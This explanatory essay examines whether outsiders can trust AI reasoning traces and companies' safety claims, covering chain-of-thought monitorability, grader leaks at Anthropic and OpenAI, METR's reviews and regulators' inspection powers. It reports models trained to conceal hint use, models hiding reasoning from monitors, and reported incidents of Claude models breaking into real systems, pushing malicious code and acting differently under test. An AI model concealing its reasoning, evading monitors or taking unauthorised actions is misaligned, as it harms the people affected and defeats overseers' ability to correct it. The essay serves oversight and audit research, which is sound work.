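*Believe it or Not*, a study at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, shows how badly a model's written reasoning can mislead. Singhal and Kumar trained the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to use hints without mentioning them and to invent plausible reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned a hint. So for at least 60 of every 100 questions, the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one and the text gave some other reason. Because the researchers trained the model to do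 this, the result shows what training can produce, not how often ordinary training produces it. But someone who read only the text would have seen sensible reasoning that led to a correct answer.

Singhal and Kumar also looked for the concealment inside the model. They took transcoders trained to imitate the original Gemma and ran them on the retrained version. Wherever the transcoders failed, retraining had presumably added something new, and most of the failures were in layers 20 to 23. Two features were active on every prompt they tested in the retrained model but never in the original. However, the method couldn't distinguish the use of hints from harmless changes in answer format, because the hint-specific signal was about a tenth the size of the total change. An auditor would also need the original model for comparison.

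Good results on hint tests may not carry over to other questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and Potts that one method gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint, but only 2 points on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues' own system, CHIVE, doesn't need planted hints. When they ran it on reasoning models, it found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the chain of thought, including some where the written reasoning was unfaithful.

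Researchers can also test a stated reason by making it less believable. Anthropic did this after Claude Mythos 5 persistently tried to publish malicious code on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. The model had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. So its stated belief doesn't seem to have been what allowed it to go ahead. All of these tests require changing the prompt and rerunning the model, which the applicant can't do.

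### What happens when training grades the reasoning

Companies train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader has access only to the final answer, training rewards reasoning for being useful, but if the grader also has access to the reasoning, training may reward it for looking good.

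Suppose a bank trains a model to predict who will repay a loan. The model gets 10 points for a correct prediction and loses 5 if its reasoning mentions a postcode. It is right 80% of the time when it uses postcodes and 75% when it doesn't. Using postcodes openly therefore averages 3 points per prediction, ignoring them averages 7.5, and using them without mentioning them averages 8. The bank may have meant to stop the model from using postcodes, but its scoring rewards concealing their use most. OpenAI ran into the same problem in its 2025 study. When it penalised reasoning about cheating, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

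A refused loan applicant who reads reasoning about his income and debts can't tell whether the model ignored his postcode or learned not to mention it. How much he can learn from the reasoning depends on how often the model would have mentioned the postcode if it had mattered. Suppose postcodes decide 100 of a bank's 1,000 refusals. If the model mentions the postcode in 80 of those 100 cases and in none of the others, 920 refusals come without a mention, and only 20 of them, about 2%, depended on the postcode. If grading has cut the mentions from 80 to 5, 995 refusals come without a mention, and 95 of them, about 9.5%, depended on the postcode. The applicant would have put the chance at 10% before reading anything, so he has learned almost nothing from the reasoning.

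A bank that never grades the reasoning may still end up with uninformative text. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models became harder to monitor after training on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the style of various personas, although the training neither told them to hide anything nor rewarded them for evading a monitor. Telling them to hide things made them even harder to monitor. Their reasoning remained more informative on long tasks and on side tasks that required a lot of thought, which fits the idea that models reveal more when they need to write out their reasoning to do the task.

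Reading about monitors can have a similar effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces an experiment in which an open-weight OpenAI model learned from invented documents to conceal product defects from customers. The model then read more documents describing a monitor that read its reasoning and would have the model shut down if it found signs of concealment. None of these documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model kept denying defects and revealed less of its strategy in its reasoning.

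Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage made reasoning easier to monitor in all three damaged models they tried, including one whose reasoning had been trained against a monitor. It could help developers a great deal, but it helps the applicant less, because reasoning about high debts can predict a refusal well even if the postcode caused it.

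A provider that wants to mislead outsiders may not need to train the model to do so. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' lack of control as reassuring. By September, Gizmodo reports, the company's own tests showed that Astra sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately when told that a monitor was present. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though it found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. That situation is artificial for a developer, but a bank with something to hide could put the same instruction in its prompt.

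### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Both companies try to keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning, and both have accidentally exposed it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let graders see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic was unclear about whether avoiding this was a priority.

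Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives new estimates in section 5.2.3, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The table lists them next to OpenAI's figure for one of its models.

| Model | Share of training episodes in which a grader could see the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
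| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The Claude figures are lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it thought it had removed almost all of the leaks, then found more when it looked further. Its estimate for Mythos Preview is lower than its April estimate, perhaps because the new figures count only episodes later used for training. Webull, an investment platform, reports that new controls aim to bring leakage below 0.1%.

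Anthropic concluded that the leak had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. The effect appeared in SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a monitor can catch a model secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The company saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Greenblatt guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answers, so that rewards for good answers also shape the reasoning.

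Redwood Research thinks Anthropic could have caught the larger error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what its graders saw. If the error affected 8% of episodes, a sample of that size would miss it only about once in 4,000 attempts. But the same size sample would catch an error affecting 0.01% of episodes only about 1% of the time. For rarer leaks, Redwood suggests altering only the reasoning in many transcripts and checking whether the scores change. An outside auditor could run this check too if the company gave her its graders and a fair sample of transcripts.

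OpenAI built a system that detects training on reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI thought this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. This was mainly because seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

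The reviewer mostly agreed, and found that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the leak had caused. But the evidence couldn't rule out a rarer kind of damage. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or 15 per million episodes overall, and the grader penalized it only in those episodes. The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

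Whether 15 in a million episodes is enough to teach a model anything depends on the total number of episodes, and OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret. In OpenAI's experiments, similar or greater amounts of grading didn't noticeably change the reasoning, but those experiments concerned other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that the scenario was unlikely but that they couldn't share their reasons.

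The reviewer distinguishes three ways to treat what a company leaves out. A reader who assumes that the missing facts support OpenAI will find its case very reasonable. A reader who ignores any claim made without evidence will find it somewhat weaker. The reviewer calls the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who assumes that OpenAI selected its facts to persuade. Most colleagues debugging a model together can make the first assumption, but a regulator may have to make the third.

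### Summaries of the reasoning

Most users never see a leading model's full reasoning. Companies usually show them a summary, often written by another model. One motive is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's transcripts. thezvi accepts this as a good reason to withhold the full text but regrets what users lose.

A summary adds another step that could go wrong for the applicant. If the full reasoning contains one sentence about his postcode among fifty about his finances, the summary may leave out that sentence to save space. The bank may not know about the sentence either, since it may receive only summaries from the AI company whose model it rents. The applicant then has to trust the bank, the AI company and the model that wrote the summary.

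Up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing when AISI tested it on long simulated cyberattacks, according to the system card quoted by The Stack. AISI also found the raw reasoning more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. A cryptographic proof like the one Solberg built could show that a particular model wrote a particular chain of thought, but it wouldn't cover a summary unless the company also proved how it had produced the summary from the full text.

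### Should companies have to preserve readable reasoning?

In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and other organisations argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that readable reasoning was a safety opportunity that companies could easily lose. The paper, co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that monitors miss some misbehaviour, but recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the paper asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, and that the EU's code of practice turns this into a filing to the AI Office.

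OpenAI has since published unwelcome results about its own models. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes 13 evaluations that OpenAI researchers built, including tests that change something in the prompt. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The company released Astra anyway, partly because the model was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's tests. In this case, a duty to report produced useful information but didn't preserve monitorability.

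Competition makes it harder to preserve readable reasoning. If a less readable architecture makes models more capable, a company that avoids it may fall behind. Fortune (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Pachocki worried that confused press reports would start a "race into unmonitorability". Publicity about a technique can encourage rivals to copy it, so companies have reason to be careful about what they disclose. That hardly justifies withholding the information from regulators.

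Another objection is that OpenAI's two main indicators, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning, are by OpenAI's own account imperfect proxies for monitorability. A company that had to reach a minimum score could also train its models to do well on the test without making them more open elsewhere. Redwood Research thinks focusing too much on accidental grading would be a mistake, because rewards for answers and training on the output of earlier models may do more damage.

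These objections apply to relying on a single score or a single ban, not to publishing several measurements, which are increasingly needed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable had weakened in AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on all leading companies to publish, as OpenAI already has, how long a task their models can complete without written reasoning and how this changes as the models get better at predicting text.

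### What outsiders would need to confirm

Before a regulator could treat a chain of thought as evidence of why a bank refused someone, somebody other than the bank and its supplier would have to confirm several facts:

- The text is the complete reasoning, and it came from the model that made the decision.
- The prompt contained no instruction to leave anything out.
- The regulator knows which graders could see the reasoning during training, in how many episodes, and what they rewarded.
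- The regulator knows whether the model learned from the output of earlier models, and whether graders had seen their reasoning.
- The model can't make the same decisions equally well when it has to answer without writing anything first.
- In tests on real loan files, the reasoning mentions a postcode when changing the postcode changes the decision.

Commitments and proofs can help with the first two. The facts about graders and earlier models are in the developer's training records, which a bank that rents its model probably can't see either. An auditor can establish the last two by running the model, unless it recognises the tests and behaves differently. But an auditor who can change postcodes and rerun the model can already find out whether it discriminates, so the written reasoning mainly helps her choose what to test.

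Reasoning that counts against the bank needs less confirmation. If the model wrote that it was refusing an applicant because of where he lived, the bank can hardly have trained it to write that in order to look good. The model could still be wrong about its own reasons, as Mythos 5 seems to have been about the simulation, but a court would have good grounds to order the bank to hand over the model.

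## How do outsiders check what AI companies say about the insides of their models?

Most people who read an AI company's safety claims must rely on a document that the company wrote about a model whose weights it keeps secret. They can't order the company to hand over the model, as a court can order a bank to do.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment". Misalignment means aims or habits that the developer didn't intend, and it is pervasive if it affects the model's behaviour generally, not just in certain contexts. Anthropic bases the claim on its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training processes, the way it trained the new models, and an alignment assessment, which is a large set of tests for bad behaviour.

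Anthropic's alignment assessments include readings of a model's internal activity. In one experiment, for example, suppressing the signs of test awareness made Claude Mythos Preview behave worse.

A reader without access to a model's weights can still check a company's reasoning. If the company reports that its model behaves well in tests, but also that its conduct gets worse when it stops detecting that it is being tested, she can conclude that the test scores overstate how well the model behaves. She can also test the behaviour of any model on sale. But the August report's argument about misalignment centres on Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2", which outsiders can't prompt because they can't identify it.

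She can't check whether the suppressed pattern really represents test awareness, whether suppressing it disturbed something else, or how many similar experiments gave a different result. In principle, a company could commit to its weights and prove that an experiment on them gave the reported numbers. But the company would still choose which experiments to report, so an outsider would have to look at the rest.

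### Five reviews by METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What Anthropic showed METR | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, sample test data, answers to questions | Agreed |
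| March 2026 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Full report and other material | Agreed, with doubts about the alignment assessment |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Additional non-public material | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Agreed as a best guess |
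| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might have been crossed |

METR agreed with the main conclusion every time, but it relied less and less on Anthropic's arguments.

The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run for duties that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

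METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR tested this conclusion. METR first gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look more innocent than it was. METR also asked Anthropic to make the answers available to its employees, which would give them a chance to object if they knew an answer was wrong.

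METR also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers. It managed only one interview before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The checklist did expose one mistake. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The first answer could have been wrong without anyone lying, because the company hadn't looked into the question closely enough.

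Anthropic estimated how much the effective computing power used for training had grown between an earlier model and Opus 4, which helped it rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR saw some of the method but couldn't directly verify the estimates. However, METR had already measured, for other purposes, how long a software task the models could complete.

METR also doubted some of the evidence that Anthropic's methods could find hidden misalignment. Anthropic had cited auditing games, including one by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those with the training data, caught behaviours so broad and easy to trigger. The games provided little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch something rarer or subtler.

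### Agreement for other reasons

For the March 2026 review, Anthropic let METR read five passages that it withheld from the public version. METR's main disagreement was again about the alignment assessment, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the tests and the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

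A company's record may also show no incidents because nobody has found them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

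That case came from a test, not public use, so it doesn't contradict METR's March review. But it happened before METR wrote the review, and apparently nobody knew about it then. METR had already advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents if it wanted to use their absence as evidence. Anthropic's own search had missed this fourth case, which the company found while preparing evidence for an outsider. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

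The May 2026 review was harsher. In its report, Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

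By the third review, METR was mostly relying on evidence it could have gathered without Anthropic's report. Someone who read only the verdicts might miss this and conclude that Anthropic had made its case all three times.

### The October 2026 review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

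The claim under review was that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. Anthropic had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

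This endorsement is weaker than it appears. Anthropic argued that its models probably had no serious hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if they did. It also argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If the verdict rests mainly on limited capabilities, readings of the models' internal activity did little to support it, because they are mostly evidence about what a model is inclined to do rather than what it can do.

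An argument that relies on models' limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. A month after the review, METR published another report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If this is right, the main reason for METR's agreement is getting weaker, and METR will find it harder to tell when it no longer holds. Anthropic itself lists two relevant limitations, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

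Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave the examples out, since describing how a monitor fails can help someone evade it. But anyone who relied on the public version would have overrated the monitoring.

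Without METR's review, readers would have had to guess whether the missing evidence about the monitoring favoured the company. METR told them that the missing examples were unfavourable, but did not reveal what they were.

METR also admitted in the review that it wasn't confident its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which limits how much its verdict is worth. Suppose one safety claim in ten is false, and a reviewer agrees with 95% of the true ones. If she also agrees with 60% of the false ones, her agreement lowers the chance that a claim is false from 10% to about 6.6%. If she agrees with only 10% of the false ones, it lowers the chance to about 1.2%. Nobody knows METR's real figures, but the more a reviewer doubts that she would notice a problem, the closer she is likely to be to the first case.

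### More access and less to read

Anthropic made small redactions to its 2025 pilot report, covering technical details such as how it filters training data, and marked where each one was. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions, confirmed that the marks were accurate, and thought that nearly all the missing details made no difference to its assessment.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. The *Frontier Risk Report* states that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies redacted anything important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR to know which facts were important can therefore stop worrying about most of the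 gaps.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. In October 2026, it began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team does, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). It also gave them company hardware and a place to work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential details.

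So the reviewers with the most access published the smallest share of their evidence. This may be hard to avoid, because reviewers who see a company's most valuable secrets learn more that they can't repeat. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

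One redaction involved a single sentence in Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may have been true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the company was to a doubling, or how unsure it was whether it had already passed one.

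The line mattered because it was connected to a threshold at which Anthropic considers the risk to have changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What an auditor still has to assume

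The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, proposed in January 2026 that auditors of AI companies should state how much assurance their audits give, on a scale of four levels. The lowest level is a time-limited audit in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The highest is continuous verification, designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This level would be strong enough to support international agreements.

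Such a scale is useful because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from a week of reading to years of inspection. The forms of access in METR's reviews can be ranked similarly, by how much an auditor has to assume about the company.

| What the auditor gets | What she still has to assume |
|---|---|
| The public report and the model on sale | The company ran the tests it describes and left out nothing important |
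| The full internal report | The company's staff wrote an accurate and complete report for their own use |
| Answers to questions and private interviews | The people she asks know the facts and tell her the truth |
| Nearly the same access as the company's own risk team | The company keeps no relevant records outside the systems she can search |
| Continuous independent checks of records and computers | Insiders haven't managed to fake evidence from several sources at once |

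With each step, more people would have to cooperate in a deception. A single manager could leave a bad result out of a public report. To hide it from someone who can search the company's systems and talk to its engineers in private, the manager would need many colleagues to delete records and keep quiet.

Better access helps less against honest error, because an auditor can't learn from a company's records about a problem nobody has noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for one class of chemical and biological risks after it disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, so an auditor who asked whether the safeguard was running might have got a sincere but false "yes".

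An auditor can catch more errors of this kind by producing her own evidence. Britain's AISI did this when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI carried out these runs itself, so it didn't need Anthropic to choose or describe them.

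Both then tested newer models, which behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had noticed that they were being evaluated. More runs of the same test can't easily settle this, because both explanations predict good behaviour in a test. Evidence from the models' activations might help, but collecting it requires the weights, which Anthropic holds. An outside tester can therefore establish what a model did but may still depend on the company to find out why.

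### What authorities may inspect

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots and agents run on. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a model's developer. If those aren't enough, or if it is investigating an EU-wide risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

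For an evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, the interface through which other programs use a model, normally gives an evaluator only black-box access. The article doesn't name weights or activations. "Further appropriate technical means" could well cover them, but a company might argue that queries and source code are enough. An official who wanted to repeat an experiment like the one on Mythos Preview would first need to win that argument.

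A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so a company can't refuse access just because the information would help its competitors. Officials could therefore read information that a public report leaves out.

The Act's rules apply to models that a company places on the EU market. It is less clear how far the Commission could examine a model that a company uses only internally, although several of the risks in Anthropic's report come from such use.

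No US federal statute gives officials a general right to inspect the inside of a frontier model. Government experts test some models before release under voluntary arrangements. An agency with wider powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, can also demand documents, but only when it has something to investigate, such as a company it suspects of deceiving consumers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions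 for five years.

The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that makes an honest and reasonable mistake in interpreting its models' activations does not violate this ban. The statute does not give California the right to inspect a model's internals to check what the company says.

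A company can meet a duty to publish a framework without committing to much in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz discusses a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

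### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier company should give embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and six people do seem few for a company that produces hundreds of millions of transcripts.

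Gyges's other complaint is about independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

METR runs on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models. A reviewer that depended on fees would have more reason to please the company, as accounting firms do when they hope to be rehired. But METR still needs the companies' goodwill, because they decide whether to give it access again.

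The published reviews are some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to Anthropic. METR wrote that Anthropic's survey had been miscounted, that its monitoring was weaker than it looked, and that its misalignment report fell far short. A captured reviewer would probably have been kinder. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use.

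The right to publish would matter most in that case. Anthropic held a veto over the October review. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the newer arrangement Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, although it could still redact non-public information from the November assessment. METR is allowed to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Under these terms, a company would have to break the agreement openly to suppress a bad verdict.

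Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, it is very hard to tell a careful investigation from a careless one, and a company can get away with choosing a friendly reviewer. The November assessment falls short of this standard, although METR didn't choose the redactions.

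Companies have real reasons for secrecy. Details of how a monitor works can help someone evade it, and details of training methods can help a competitor catch up. Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it counts both incidents as near misses.

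Working on Anthropic's hardware reduces this risk because less material has to leave the company, but it doesn't remove the risk from publication. Outsiders can't easily assess the reason Anthropic gave for its November redactions. Information that would speed up other developers could be dangerous to release, but it is also commercially valuable, so the company would want to keep it secret even if releasing it were safe.

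A second reviewer could help without the evidence being made public. AISI or the European Commission's experts could read the same unredacted evidence under a duty of confidentiality, and each reviewer could publish its own verdict. If reviewers with different funders, friends and legal powers agreed, it would be harder to attribute their verdict to one group's loyalties. If they disagreed, the public would know that the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.
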